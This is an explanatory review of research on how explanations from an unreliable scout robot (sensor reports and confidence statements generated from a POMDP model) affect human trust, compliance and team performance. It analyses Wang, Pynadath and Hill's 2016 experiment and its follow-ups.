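# How explanations from an unreliable AI teammate affect trust, compliance and team performance

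## Trust, compliance and explanation in human-machine teams

In a human-machine team, a robot or AI teammate gathers information and recommends what to do, and a person makes the final decision. The teammate is seldom right every time. Its designers can have it explain itself by reporting what its sensors detected, giving a probability that its recommendation is right, or stating the cause of a mistake afterward. Researchers in robotics, psychology and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have tried to determine how these explanations affect the person's trust and decisions and the team's performance.

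In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill describe a simulated reconnaissance mission in which a scout robot scans each building and tells a person whether it is safe to enter. The person can put on protective gear first, but this takes time. If the robot's camera misses a gunman and the robot reports that the building is safe, a person who enters without the gear is killed.

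Things may have gone wrong because the person trusted the robot too much, or because they had doubts but went in anyway when time was short. The robot may have given no sign that this recommendation was unreliable, or it may have given one that the person overlooked. A questionnaire can detect excessive trust, but researchers need a log of decisions to see what the person did with a doubtful recommendation.

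### Trust and compliance

Much of the vocabulary for trust in these teams comes from research on workplaces. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the trusting person, whether or not that person can monitor or control them. They named three qualities that make the other party seem worthy of trust. Ability is skill within a domain, so a manager may trust an analyst with the figures but not with a call to an important client. Benevolence is the wish to do the trusting person good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Mayer and colleagues distinguished these qualities, which build trust, from trust itself.

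The scheme needs some adjustment for machines, since a robot has no goodwill in the ordinary sense. Lee and See's review *Trust in automation*, which much later work builds on, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It replaces ability, integrity and benevolence with performance (what the automation does, and how reliably), process (whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (whether people are using it for what its designers intended).

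Reported trust is what a person says on a questionnaire about how far the teammate deserves trust. Wang and colleagues adapted a scale for Mayer's three qualities to their robot, with scores from 1 to 7, and analysed only the items on ability, because their explanations concerned the robot's sensing and decisions and did not touch on its motives or principles. A trust score in their work therefore records how capable the person thinks the robot is. That is narrower than a willingness to depend on it. It is also a different thing from the robot's actual ability, meaning how often its recommendations are correct, which the experimenter sets. (Studies of automated aids usually call this reliability.)

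Compliance is a behaviour, measured as the share of recommendations, right or wrong, that the person follows. Trust increases compliance, but people can comply without trust or trust without complying. Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee who cooperates with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish that colleague for any harm. Lee and See describe trust as part of a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. Workload, lack of time and a person's confidence in their own skill all affect the last step. Someone who trusts the scout robot may still put on the gear because a mistake would be fatal, while someone who distrusts it may follow it because they have no other information.

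Some researchers define compliance more narrowly. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) starts from a usage in which compliance means acting on an alarm and reliance means taking no precautions when the alarm is silent. Under that usage, putting on protective gear after a "dangerous" call would be compliance, and entering without it after a "safe" call would be reliance. Wang and colleagues count both as compliance. Their faulty robot errs only by calling dangerous buildings safe, so misplaced compliance in their task always leaves the person unprotected.

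### Following good advice and rejecting bad advice

A compliance rate mixes good decisions with bad ones. To separate them, one has to know for each recommendation whether it was right.

| | The recommendation is right | The recommendation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The person follows it | Correct acceptance | Misuse |
| The person overrides it | Disuse | Correct rejection |

The terms misuse and disuse go back to Parasuraman and Riley, who used misuse for overreliance on automation in general and disuse for its neglect or underuse. The table applies the terms more narrowly, to single pieces of advice, as *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) does. The person who met the gunman committed misuse. Chen and colleagues add a case missing from the table, in which a person rightly overrides a wrong recommendation but then makes another wrong choice. This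 cannot happen when the only options are gear and no gear.

Suppose an AI teammate gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. One person follows all 80 and rejects the other 20. A second person rejects 20 of the right ones and follows everything else, including all 20 errors. Both comply 80% of the time, but the first makes 100 correct decisions and the second makes 60.

The share of correct decisions is more informative, but it has a blind spot too. Write *a* for the teammate's ability, *r* for the share of right recommendations that the person follows, and *w* for the share of wrong ones. In a task with two options,

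compliance = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *w*

correct decisions = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *w*)

An explanation that helps the person sort good advice from bad raises *r*, the rate at which they follow correct advice, and lowers *w*, the rate at which they follow incorrect advice. An explanation that is merely persuasive raises both. If both rise by 10 percentage points and the teammate is right 80% of the time, the share of correct decisions still rises by 6 points, although the person has become no better at spotting errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the same gain in team accuracy can come from accepting correct advice more often or from telling correct and incorrect advice apart. Distinguishing these two causes requires measuring *r* and *w* separately.

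When a person could have judged the case alone, a decision that matches the AI's recommendation may mean only that the two would have agreed anyway. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that the person chooses the AI's recommendation given that it differs from their own judgment. Measuring this requires recording the person's judgment before they see the advice. In most of the experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), participants decided alone, saw the advice and could then revise their decision. The problem is smaller when a person is about to enter an unsearched building and has little information besides what the robot provides.

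### Calibration

A person's trust or reliance is calibrated when it matches what the teammate can do. Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, which leads to misuse, and distrust as trust that falls short of them, which leads to disuse.

A person's trust can match a robot's overall reliability and still be of little use in a given case. Someone who correctly believes that the robot is right about 80% of the time has well-calibrated trust in the general sense, but does not know whether its call at the next door is right. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best available policy is to follow the robot every time and accept 20 errors in 100 decisions. Following it on a random 80% of occasions, to match the odds, yields only 68 correct decisions instead of 80.

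To do better, a person has to calibrate trust case by case. Lee and See describe two forms of this. Trust with high temporal specificity changes with the automation's capability from moment to moment. Trust can also have high functional specificity, which means it attaches to particular parts of the automation, so a person might trust the robot's microphone but doubt its camera. According to Mishra and colleagues, people need cues that vary from case to case to calibrate this way, because output of the same kind on every trial gives them no reason to follow one recommendation and override the next.

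Whether to follow a "safe" call also depends on how much time is at stake. If the gear takes one minute and missing a gunman loses the team twenty, wearing the gear saves time on average whenever the chance of danger is above one in twenty. A "safe" call that is 80% likely to be right leaves a one in five chance of danger, so a person should wear the gear despite the call. Most of the time the building will turn out to have been safe, and the precaution will appear in the table as disuse. Because the four categories are assigned with hindsight, many of a cautious person's decisions can be classed as disuse even if the reasoning behind them was sound.

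More trust in an unreliable teammate is therefore not in itself a gain. If an explanation makes people trust a robot with a broken camera more, and changes nothing else, they will enter more buildings unprotected, including some with gunmen inside. Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise with transparency, since information that reveals a system to be unreliable should lower it. Wang and colleagues aim to help people know when to trust the robot and when not to. A rise in trust can still be reasonable if the explanation lets people recognise the robot's bad calls, because the robot is then more useful than its error rate alone would suggest.

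*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) defines trust as warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. This can be tested by changing the system's trustworthiness and checking whether trust changes with it. By that standard, trust that stays equally high however often the robot errs is unwarranted, even if the person happens to have a reliable robot. The test is also a reason to vary a teammate's ability and its explanations in the same experiment.

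### Transparency and the timing of explanations

Chen and colleagues define transparency as how well an interface lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. They based the structure of their Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model on the work of Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher who divided situation awareness into perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together and predicting what will happen next.

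At level 1 of the SAT model, the operator sees the agent's current state, its goals and the action it proposes, for example that the robot has surveyed the building and recommends going in without protective gear. Level 2 covers the agent's reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers projected outcomes, including the likelihood of success or failure and the uncertainty in those projections, such as the chance of injury to a person who enters unprotected. Operators do not have to go through the levels in order, and one who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely result. More information also gives the operator more to read, which may increase workload.

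Real explanations do not always fit one level. An observation explanation states what the teammate's sensors detected, so it describes both the teammate's current state and the grounds for its recommendation. A confidence statement gives the teammate's own probability, as a number, that its recommendation is right. It fits best with the uncertainty at level 3, although it may concern the current state of the building rather than a prediction.

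People also do not necessarily take in everything an interface displays. Wang and colleagues use "transparency" to mean perceived understanding, measured by participants' agreement with statements such as "I understand the robot's decision-making process". They acknowledge that this does not establish whether participants actually understood the process, which would require testing their knowledge.

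Timing limits what an explanation can do. Before the task, a designer can tell people what kinds of error to expect and why. This helps them form a sensible estimate of the teammate's overall reliability. It can also help with single cases if it names conditions they will recognise later, such as a camera that fails in dark rooms. Wang and colleagues contrast their explanations with those in earlier work by Dzindolet and colleagues, which came before the interaction and in effect excused the aid's later failures. The robot in Wang and colleagues' study explains each recommendation as it makes it, while the person can still put on protective gear. An explanation after an error comes too late for that decision, but it may help with the next one and may change how the person feels about the teammate.

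Trust repair refers to words or actions meant to restore trust after an error. Restoring trust and preventing its loss call for different experiments. To show that an explanation restored trust, an experiment needs trust ratings before the error, after the error and after the explanation. It also needs a comparison group that received no explanation, because trust may recover unaided as correct recommendations accumulate. If ratings in the explained group go from 6 to 4 to 5 while the comparison group stays at 4 after the error, the explanation has restored half of the lost trust. To show that explanations prevented a loss of trust, they must begin before the first error, and the comparison group must see the same errors without explanations. The scout robot gave explanations from the start of the mission, so any benefit to trust in that experiment is evidence about prevention.

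### Three questions about an unreliable teammate

Explanations from an unreliable AI teammate may affect trust, compliance and team performance differently.

A questionnaire can establish whether reported trust rises, but for the reasons above, we can't call a rise good or bad until we know how people act on it.

Determining whether explanations improve decisions requires logs of what people did, split by whether each recommendation was right. An explanation can make people better at accepting correct recommendations but worse at rejecting incorrect ones, or the reverse, and may still raise the total number of correct decisions.

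To test whether explanations help a team with an unreliable teammate do as well as it would with an able one, an experiment needs a comparison group whose teammate makes few or no mistakes. Without that group, researchers can find that explanations make a poor teammate better to work with, but not how much of the gap to a good teammate they close. Team results also don't follow directly from the number of correct decisions. In the scout mission, a single fatal mistake sends the team back to the beginning, while a person who puts on the gear at every door will survive but may finish late.

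## How a robot turns its own reasoning into an explanation

The scout robot's explanations come from the same mathematical model it uses to choose its recommendations, so they can be no better than that model. Earlier researchers had written their explanations by hand. In *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) wanted a method that other robots could reuse, so they built software that puts values from the robot's model into English sentences.

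### Acting on uncertain readings

The model is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which describes an agent that has to act without seeing the true state of the world. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998), the standard account of the method, gives the example of a robot finding its way around an office building. The robot sometimes rolls too far, and its sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner, so even with a map it can't be sure where it is. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken. In an ordinary Markov decision process the agent always knows the present state, but in a POMDP it has to use imperfect observations to work out how probable each state is.

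The resulting set of probabilities is called the robot's belief. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that tracking only the most probable state isn't enough in general, because a robot also needs to know how uncertain it is. If it is lost, it may need to stop and look for a landmark. A scout that stored only "probably safe" would treat a building with a 60% chance of being safe like one with a 98% chance. A properly computed belief also sums up everything useful in the robot's past readings, so the robot doesn't need to store them.

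Formally, a POMDP is a list of six things, (*S*, *A*, *P*, *Ω*, *O*, *R*). In the reconnaissance mission they are as follows.

- *S* is the set of possible states of the world. A state includes the positions of the robot and the person, the person's health, the time used so far, and whether the building contains gunmen or dangerous chemicals. The robot cannot see these dangers directly.
- *A* is the set of actions. The robot can move to another location, and on arrival it can declare a building safe or unsafe.
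- *P* gives the probability of each new state after an action. The robot's moves always succeed. If it declares a building with chemicals safe, the person's health will probably fall, but not certainly, since the person may put on the gear anyway.
- *Ω* is the set of possible observations, such as the chemical sensor detecting something or the camera finding nobody.
- *O* gives the probability of each observation in each state. It contains the sensors' error rates: how often they miss a danger and how often they raise a false alarm.
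- *R* is the reward, a number for how good a state is. It is highest when the person has searched every building, rises with the person's health and falls as time passes.

Experimenters can change how the robot behaves by changing these parts. They can make it less able by feeding it bad readings, or by making it over- or underestimate how accurate its sensors are. If they give the person's health less weight in *R*, the robot may send the person into risky buildings to finish sooner. Wang and colleagues treat changing this weight as a way to vary the robot's benevolence. If experimenters give time less weight, the robot may scan a building repeatedly until it is almost certain.

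### From a reading to a recommendation

When a reading arrives, the robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule. If *b* is the old belief, *a* the last action and *o* the new observation, then the new probability of a state *s′* is

*b′*(*s′*) = *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*) × Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *b*(*s*) ÷ Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*)

where the sum runs over every state *s* that the world could have been in before. The sum gives the probability of *s′* before the robot takes the reading into account. Scanning a building doesn't change who is inside, so for the scout this is simply the old probability. The robot multiplies it by the chance of getting this reading in that state, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

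The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that one building in five contains gunmen and there are no other dangers. According to the robot's model, its camera detects gunmen 70% of the time and its microphone 80% of the time. Each gives a false alarm in 10% of safe buildings, and their errors are independent.

| Camera | Microphone | Gunmen present, with these readings | No gunmen, with these readings | Robot's belief that the building is safe |
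|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Silent | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.012 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648 | 98% |
| Silent | Alarm | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.048 | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.072 | 60% |
| Alarm | Silent | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.028 | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.072 | 72% |
| Alarm | Alarm | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.112 | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008 | 7% |

When neither sensor raises an alarm, the probability that the building is safe is 0.648/0.660, or about 98%. When only the microphone raises an alarm, the probability falls to 0.072/0.120, or 60%. The disagreement between the sensors makes the robot much less certain, although "safe" is still the more likely answer.

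To decide what to recommend, the robot then simulates how each possible declaration would affect the person's health and the time taken, weights the outcomes by its belief, and picks the declaration with the highest expected reward. It plans only for its current belief and looks a limited number of steps ahead, instead of working out a complete plan for every belief it could have.

Suppose the designers count an injury as twice as bad as the delay from putting on gear, and only the microphone has raised an alarm. The chance of gunmen is 40%, so going in unprotected has an expected harm of 0.8 delays, against 1 for putting on the gear, and the robot says "safe". If an injury counted as twenty delays, the expected harm would be 8 and the robot would say "dangerous" on the same evidence. A recommendation therefore includes a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which the person may not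 share. If the robot states its confidence, the person can apply their own judgement. Someone who hears "safe" with 60% confidence, and who considers an injury worse than the designers assumed, can put on the gear.

The robot's real confidence values in a later version of the mission follow the same pattern as the invented ones. *Clustering Behavior to Recognize Subjective Beliefs in Human-Agent Teams* (Pynadath, Wang and colleagues, 2018) lists them for the 15 buildings in one town. The robot was 96% or 97% confident when it correctly called 11 buildings safe, and 86% confident when it correctly called a building with a chemical threat unsafe. It was 63% confident each time it wrongly called a building with gunmen safe, which happened at three buildings.

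In this version, putting on and taking off the gear took 40 seconds, and entering a dangerous building without it added three minutes. Wearing the gear therefore saves time on average when the chance of danger is above 40 in 180, or about 22%, so a person should override any "safe" call made with less than about 78% confidence. Pynadath and colleagues give a similar cut-off, 80%, for the best strategy. The robot's "safe" calls at 63% confidence were poor advice for saving time, even if its probabilities were accurate, but a person could use the stated confidence to correct them.

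### From numbers to sentences

The robot explains a recommendation by filling in a template, a sentence with gaps for values from the model. Wang and colleagues wrote at least one template for each part of the POMDP. Their sample sentences, one of them shortened here, show how much the explanations can differ in content.

| Part of the model | What the robot looks up or calculates | Sample sentence |
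|---|---|---|
| *A*, actions | The declaration it has chosen | "I think the doctor's office is safe." |
| *S*, states | Its belief that the building is safe | "I am 67% confident about this assessment." |
| *P*, transitions | The chance of injury, averaged over its belief | "There is a 33% probability that you will be injured … without protective gear." |
| *Ω*, observations | The reading it received | "My NBC sensors have detected traces of dangerous chemicals." |
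| *O*, error rates | How often a sensor misses a danger that is there | "My image processing will fail to detect armed gunmen 30% of the time." |
| *R*, rewards | Whether the expected reward for each goal is positive or negative | "The protective gear will slow you down a little." |

NBC stands for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. An observation explanation comes from *Ω*, and a confidence statement comes from the belief about *S*. *Building Trust in a Human-Robot Team with Automatically Generated Explanations* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2015) describes a pilot study that used an earlier version of the templates. In that version, the sentence for *S* gave the probability that dangerous chemicals were present, while the later one gives the robot's confidence in its own assessment. Both sentences draw on the robot's belief, but the earlier one also names the threat.

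Any robot that runs on a POMDP could use the same six types of sentence, but someone has to write the phrases for each action, observation and goal in a new task. Participants in the 2016 experiment read only sentences built from *A*, *S* and *Ω*, and in one version also from *R*. No robot told them its injury estimates or its sensors' error rates, so the experiment cannot show whether the sentences for *P* and *O* help.

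The underlying software is PsychSim, a framework for simulating how people and groups interact. Its simulated agents plan by expected reward and have what psychologists call theory of mind, meaning that they can form beliefs about what others want and revise them as they watch what others do. PsychSim was suited to explanation because it already displayed each agent's reasoning as a branching tree of possible decisions and outcomes. Wang, Pynadath and colleagues write in *Intelligent Agents for Virtual Simulation of Human-Robot Interaction* that it did this because people who built social simulations with it had to find and repair mistakes in their models.

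The full tree often contained so much data that the important points were hard to find. PsychSim's developers therefore added a sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a decision depends on each belief, observation or goal and highlights the most influential ones. A robot can use this analysis to find out whether saving time or protecting the person contributed more to a "safe" call, and mention only that goal. The evidence that the highlighting helped users was anecdotal.

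Wang and colleagues also left some information off the participant's screen so that the robot would have something to explain. The map does not colour buildings red or green, and the screen does not show the raw sensor readings, so the participant learns what the robot found only when the robot reports it.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies only four methods, including this one, that explain an action by both what influenced it and its expected outcomes. However, the person receiving the explanation cannot reply, "Why not do this instead?" Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg made that possible for a simulated search-and-rescue robot in *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies* (2024). The user draws an alternative route, and the software compares how often each plan would achieve each goal, averaged over all the places where the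 missing person might be.

In one case from Kraske and colleagues, the robot's plan had a 73% chance of finding the target and the user's route had a 30% chance. The user's route did better that time because the user drew it after learning where the target was. Comparing these chances could show such a user that the robot's plan was still the better choice given what the robot knew at the start. The researchers left translating the explanations into plain language for later and did not test the explanations on people.

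Other researchers have replaced the templates with language models. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which 29 people compared explanations generated by a language model with a template version. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) combines a language model with a structured knowledge base and leaves tests of users' trust to future work.

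### When a sensor report helps a person decide

Observation explanations give the person the sensor readings without a probability. The person has to combine the readings themselves, and may know something about the sensors that isn't in the robot's model. Suppose the camera in the invented example has broken and no longer detects anyone, but the robot's model still uses a 70% detection rate for it. The person has worked out that the camera is broken, perhaps because the robot has twice reported that its camera found no gunmen in a building that turned out to contain them.

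At the next door the camera again finds nobody, but the microphone picks up a hostile conversation. The robot still counts the camera's result as evidence of safety, so it is 60% confident that the building is safe. The person uses only the microphone. The probability that gunmen are inside and the microphone detects them is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the probability that the building is safe and the microphone gives a false alarm is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The chance of danger is therefore 0.16 / 0.24, or about 67%, and the person should put on the gear even though the robot has said "safe". If the microphone had picked up nothing, the same calculation would have given about a 5% chance of danger.

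Without the microphone, the person still knows that the camera is broken, but once they disregard it they have no evidence about gunmen. They are left with the 20% probability they started with, which is the same at every door. Knowing exactly what is wrong with the robot therefore doesn't tell them which of its "safe" calls to reject.

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem themselves. Their first explanations reported only the findings of the chemical sensor and the camera, and the chemical sensor could not detect gunmen the camera missed. Participants in the pilot study could in principle learn that the camera was at fault, but the researchers wrote that they were still "at a loss of what to do". The researchers then added the microphone's findings. In the larger experiment, reports from all three sensors improved participants' decisions with the faulty robot, whereas reports from two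 had not.

A person who can't tell the doors apart has to treat every "safe" call alike, which can keep the team from finishing within a time limit. In the version with 15 buildings, the team had ten minutes. Wearing the gear everywhere used up all ten, and never wearing it led to four three-minute penalties, or twelve minutes in total. The person therefore needed some way to choose where to wear it.

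### Where the method breaks

The robot calculates its belief from its own model of its sensors. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that their method doesn't reward an agent merely for believing that it is in a good state, because an agent with a correct model of the world computes beliefs that match the true probabilities. If the model is wrong, the beliefs may not match. In the example with the broken camera, the robot reports 60% confidence that the building is safe when the true figure is 33%. If the robot assumed that the camera detects 99% of gunmen, the same readings would leave it 98% confident. That is as high as when both sensors were silent in the original example, so the person would get no warning from the number.

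A sentence about error rates has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues suggest that a less capable robot can reduce the damage to trust by announcing, for instance, that its chemical sensor misses one danger in five. This works for a sensor that is known to be poor, but a robot that hasn't detected a camera failure will report the old error rate.

The confidence values from the 15 buildings also show that the robot's model was wrong. The microphone and the chemical sensor in that study were perfectly accurate, so a robot with a correct model of them would have been certain of danger as soon as the microphone picked up the gunmen. This robot gave 63% for "safe", and in the town for which the values are known it was wrong all three times. The number was badly off as a probability, but it was still useful because it was lower for every wrong call than for any right one, and a person only had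 to notice the drop.

That drop depends on a second sensor. Wang and colleagues explain that the faulty robot is less confident in its mistakes because its working sensors contradict the camera. With the camera alone, the robot in the invented example would be 92% confident that a building was safe whenever the camera found nobody. A dead camera would never find anybody, so the person would hear 92% at every building, including the one in five with gunmen inside.

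Two sensors also offer less protection if they tend to miss the same gunmen. The calculation multiplies their error rates, which is correct only if their misses are independent. But both can miss a gunman who stays hidden and quiet. If the microphone missed only gunmen the camera had also missed, both would miss 20% of gunmen instead of 6%, and confidence when neither sensor detected anything should be 94% instead of 98%.

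Even a correct probability is not quite the same as confidence, and Wang and colleagues say in a footnote that they use probability as an approximation. Before scanning anything, the robot in the example could state 80% confidence that a building is safe, since four in five are. After a camera alarm and a silent microphone, it would state 72%. The two numbers are close, but the robot has no evidence about this building in the first case and conflicting sensor readings in the second. A person might want the robot to scan the building in the first case and check its camera in the second, but can't tell from the percentage alone which case applies.

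A robot's confidence statements don't help people work out what to repair. In *Is It My Looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2018) asked people after each mission to name the robot's faulty parts and scored each answer 0 or 1. The average score was 0.28 when the robot had stated its confidence and 0.41 when it had explained nothing.

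## An experiment that crossed a robot's ability with its explanations

In the main test of these explanations, Wang and colleagues had people search simulated towns with one of eight versions of the scout robot. The robot either never made a mistake or had a faulty camera, and it gave either no explanation or one of three kinds. The researchers could see whether explanations made the faulty robot more useful, and how close they brought its team's performance to that of a team with a perfect robot.

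They presented the results at two conferences in 2016. *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* appeared at the Human-Robot Interaction conference (HRI) in March, and *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* at the Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems conference (AAMAS) in May.

### The missions and the robots

Wang and colleagues recruited 220 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. Three had trained for reconnaissance or search and rescue, and only one was serving in the military. Each participant received $10 for a study of about 90 minutes.

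Each person worked with the same robot through 24 buildings, in three missions of eight. The missions had a time limit, and protective gear took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. When people entered a building, they learned whether the robot had been right. After a death, they had to search the whole town again.

The high-ability robot was right every time. The low-ability robot's camera could not detect gunmen, so it sometimes called a building with gunmen safe. Its chemical sensor and microphone worked normally. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023), a later analysis of the same data, adds that the sensor readings followed a fixed script. Everyone who had the low-ability robot therefore encountered the same mistakes in the same order.

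The publications differ on how many mistakes the robot made. The HRI paper gives an error rate of 16.7%, which is exactly 4 buildings in 24. Gurney and colleagues give the robot's accuracy as 80%. No whole number of mistakes in 24 buildings gives an error rate of exactly 20%, although 5 mistakes (20.8%) could have been rounded to 20%. The 80% figure matches the team's 2018 follow-up, in which Wang and colleagues had the robot misjudge 3 of 15 buildings. The more precise 16.7% is probably right for the 2016 experiment, and the 80% may have come from the follow-up. If 16.7% is right, a person who followed the faulty robot at every door would have decided correctly 83% of the time.

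The robots differed in what they told the person at each door.

- **No explanation.** The robot reported only that it had finished its survey and thought the building was safe or dangerous.
- **Two sensors.** It added the findings of its chemical sensor and camera. If it thought the building was dangerous, it also advised wearing the gear and mentioned that this would slow the person down a little.
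- **Three sensors.** It added the findings of all three sensors, including whether the microphone had picked up a friendly or a suspicious conversation. It no longer gave the advice about gear.
- **Confidence statement.** It added only a number, as in "I am 78% confident about this assessment."

After each mission, participants rated the robot's ability and their own understanding of its decisions. The software logged what participants did at each door. The researchers averaged each person's ratings and results over the three missions.

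### Results with the faulty robot

The AAMAS paper gives these averages for people who worked with the faulty robot.

| | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported trust (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Perceived understanding (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
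| Compliance | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |

Three-sensor reports and confidence statements each did better than both two-sensor reports and no explanation on every measure except compliance. These differences were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would produce differences that large less than 5% of the time. Given the group sizes, the mission success percentages correspond to 47 successes in 90 missions without explanations and 67 in 69 with confidence statements. The researchers found no significant difference between three-sensor reports and confidence statements.

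Without explanations, people made fewer correct decisions (72%) than they would have made by following the robot every time (83%). They overrode it about a quarter of the time, with little information to help them choose when. Some of this caution was reasonable, since unneeded gear adds a minute and missing a gunman makes the whole search fail. But these teams still failed nearly half of their missions. People who received three-sensor reports or confidence statements made more correct decisions than they would have by always following the robot, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes.

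Compliance was about 10 points higher when the robot stated its confidence than when it gave no explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant and may have been due to chance. The overall compliance rate also does not show whether people followed more of the robot's correct advice or more of its incorrect advice.

Wang and colleagues found that compliance correlated almost perfectly with correct decisions (0.96) but hardly at all with mission success (0.05). They attributed the high correlation to how rarely the robot was wrong. It also holds partly by definition, because about half of the people in the analysis had a robot that was always right, so following it meant deciding correctly. The correlation therefore gives no reason to use compliance as a measure of good decisions when a robot makes mistakes.

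People who received the two-sensor reports trusted the faulty robot no more than people who received no explanation, and they succeeded in slightly fewer missions, though the difference was not significant. In Wang and colleagues' pilot study, people who received these reports felt they understood the faulty robot better, with ratings averaging 5.0 against 4.2 without explanations. But they did no better in their missions, which suggests that feeling informed is not enough to improve performance. In the larger comparison of all four groups, the difference in perceived understanding was no longer significant.

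The failure probably occurred because the reports left out the microphone, the only working sensor that could reveal gunmen. However, when the researchers added the microphone in the three-sensor version, they also removed the advice about gear, partly to shorten the text. They considered this advice redundant, and removing it probably made little difference, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

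### How much of the ability gap the explanations closed

With the perfect robot, explanations made no significant difference to any measure. The HRI paper gives the averages for three of the four groups.

| | No explanation | Three sensors | Confidence statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported trust (1 to 7) | 6.39 | 6.57 | 6.18 |
| Perceived understanding (1 to 7) | 5.82 | 6.27 | 5.53 |
| Successful missions | 77.4% | 91.7% | 94.7% |
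| Correct decisions (and compliance) | 93.4% | 93.0% | 87.8% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that people never needed to question a robot that was always right, so they may not have read its explanations carefully. Trust and correct decisions were also close to their maximum without explanations, so they had little room to improve. Mission success had room to rise and was 14 to 17 points higher with explanations, but with fewer than 20 people in each explanation group, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size. The null result is therefore good evidence that explanations mattered less with the perfect robot than with the faulty one, but weak evidence that they had no effect.

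Explanations closed most of the gap between the faulty robot and the perfect one. When neither robot explained itself, the perfect robot's partners made correct decisions 93.4% of the time, 21.5 percentage points above the faulty robot's partners. Confidence statements raised the faulty robot's teams by 20 points, closing 93% of that gap, and three-sensor reports closed 70% of it. For reported trust, confidence statements closed 88% of the gap and three-sensor reports closed 85%. With confidence statements, the faulty robot's teams succeeded in 97% of missions, compared with 77% for teams whose perfect robot explained nothing.

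With explanations, the faulty robot's partners came close to the results people achieved with a perfect robot that gave no explanations. But the perfect robot's partners rejected about 7% of its advice, and they would have made no wrong decisions if they had followed all of it. If the target is no wrong decisions, confidence statements closed about 71% of the gap in correct decisions and three-sensor reports closed about 54%.

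These percentages compare averages, and the researchers did not test whether the remaining gaps were significant. They compared explanations only within each level of ability, because they thought comparing robots of different abilities made little sense, but they did test the overall effect of ability. In the HRI paper, teams with the perfect robot succeeded in 86% of missions and teams with the faulty robot in 78%, which was not a significant difference. Wang and colleagues took this as a possible sign that the explanations were making up for the robot's errors. In the AAMAS paper, which also includes the two-sensor groups, the difference was significant, at 83% against 68%, so explanations that did not help people decide did not make up for the faulty camera.

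### One set of participants, recruited in two rounds

The two 2016 papers report largely the same data, so one is not a replication of the other. For the groups with the faulty robot that appear in both, the averages match apart from rounding. The AAMAS paper adds the two-sensor groups. The 2015 pilot study appears to cover the first 121 of the same participants. Wang, Pynadath and colleagues reanalysed the groups with the faulty robot in *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations* (2017), and Gurney and colleagues reanalysed the whole data set in 2023. Together, the five publications therefore draw on about 200 people.

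Wang and colleagues say in the AAMAS paper that they ran the experiment in two rounds. The first compared no explanation with two-sensor reports, with 30 people assigned to each group. When the reports did not help, the researchers wrote the three-sensor and confidence versions and tested them on 25 people per group. They do not mention any new groups without explanations in the second round, and the group sizes rule them out. The numbers of people analysed, pieced together from the different papers, are as follows.

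| Round | Explanation | Faulty robot | Perfect robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 30 | 31 |
| First | Two sensors | 31 | 29 |
| Second | Three sensors | 21 | 18 |
| Second | Confidence statement | 23 | 19 |

The HRI paper swaps the group sizes for the two robots, apparently by mistake. The 2017 paper gives group sizes of 21 and 23 for the faulty robot, and the HRI paper's separate results match its overall 78% success rate for that robot only with those sizes.

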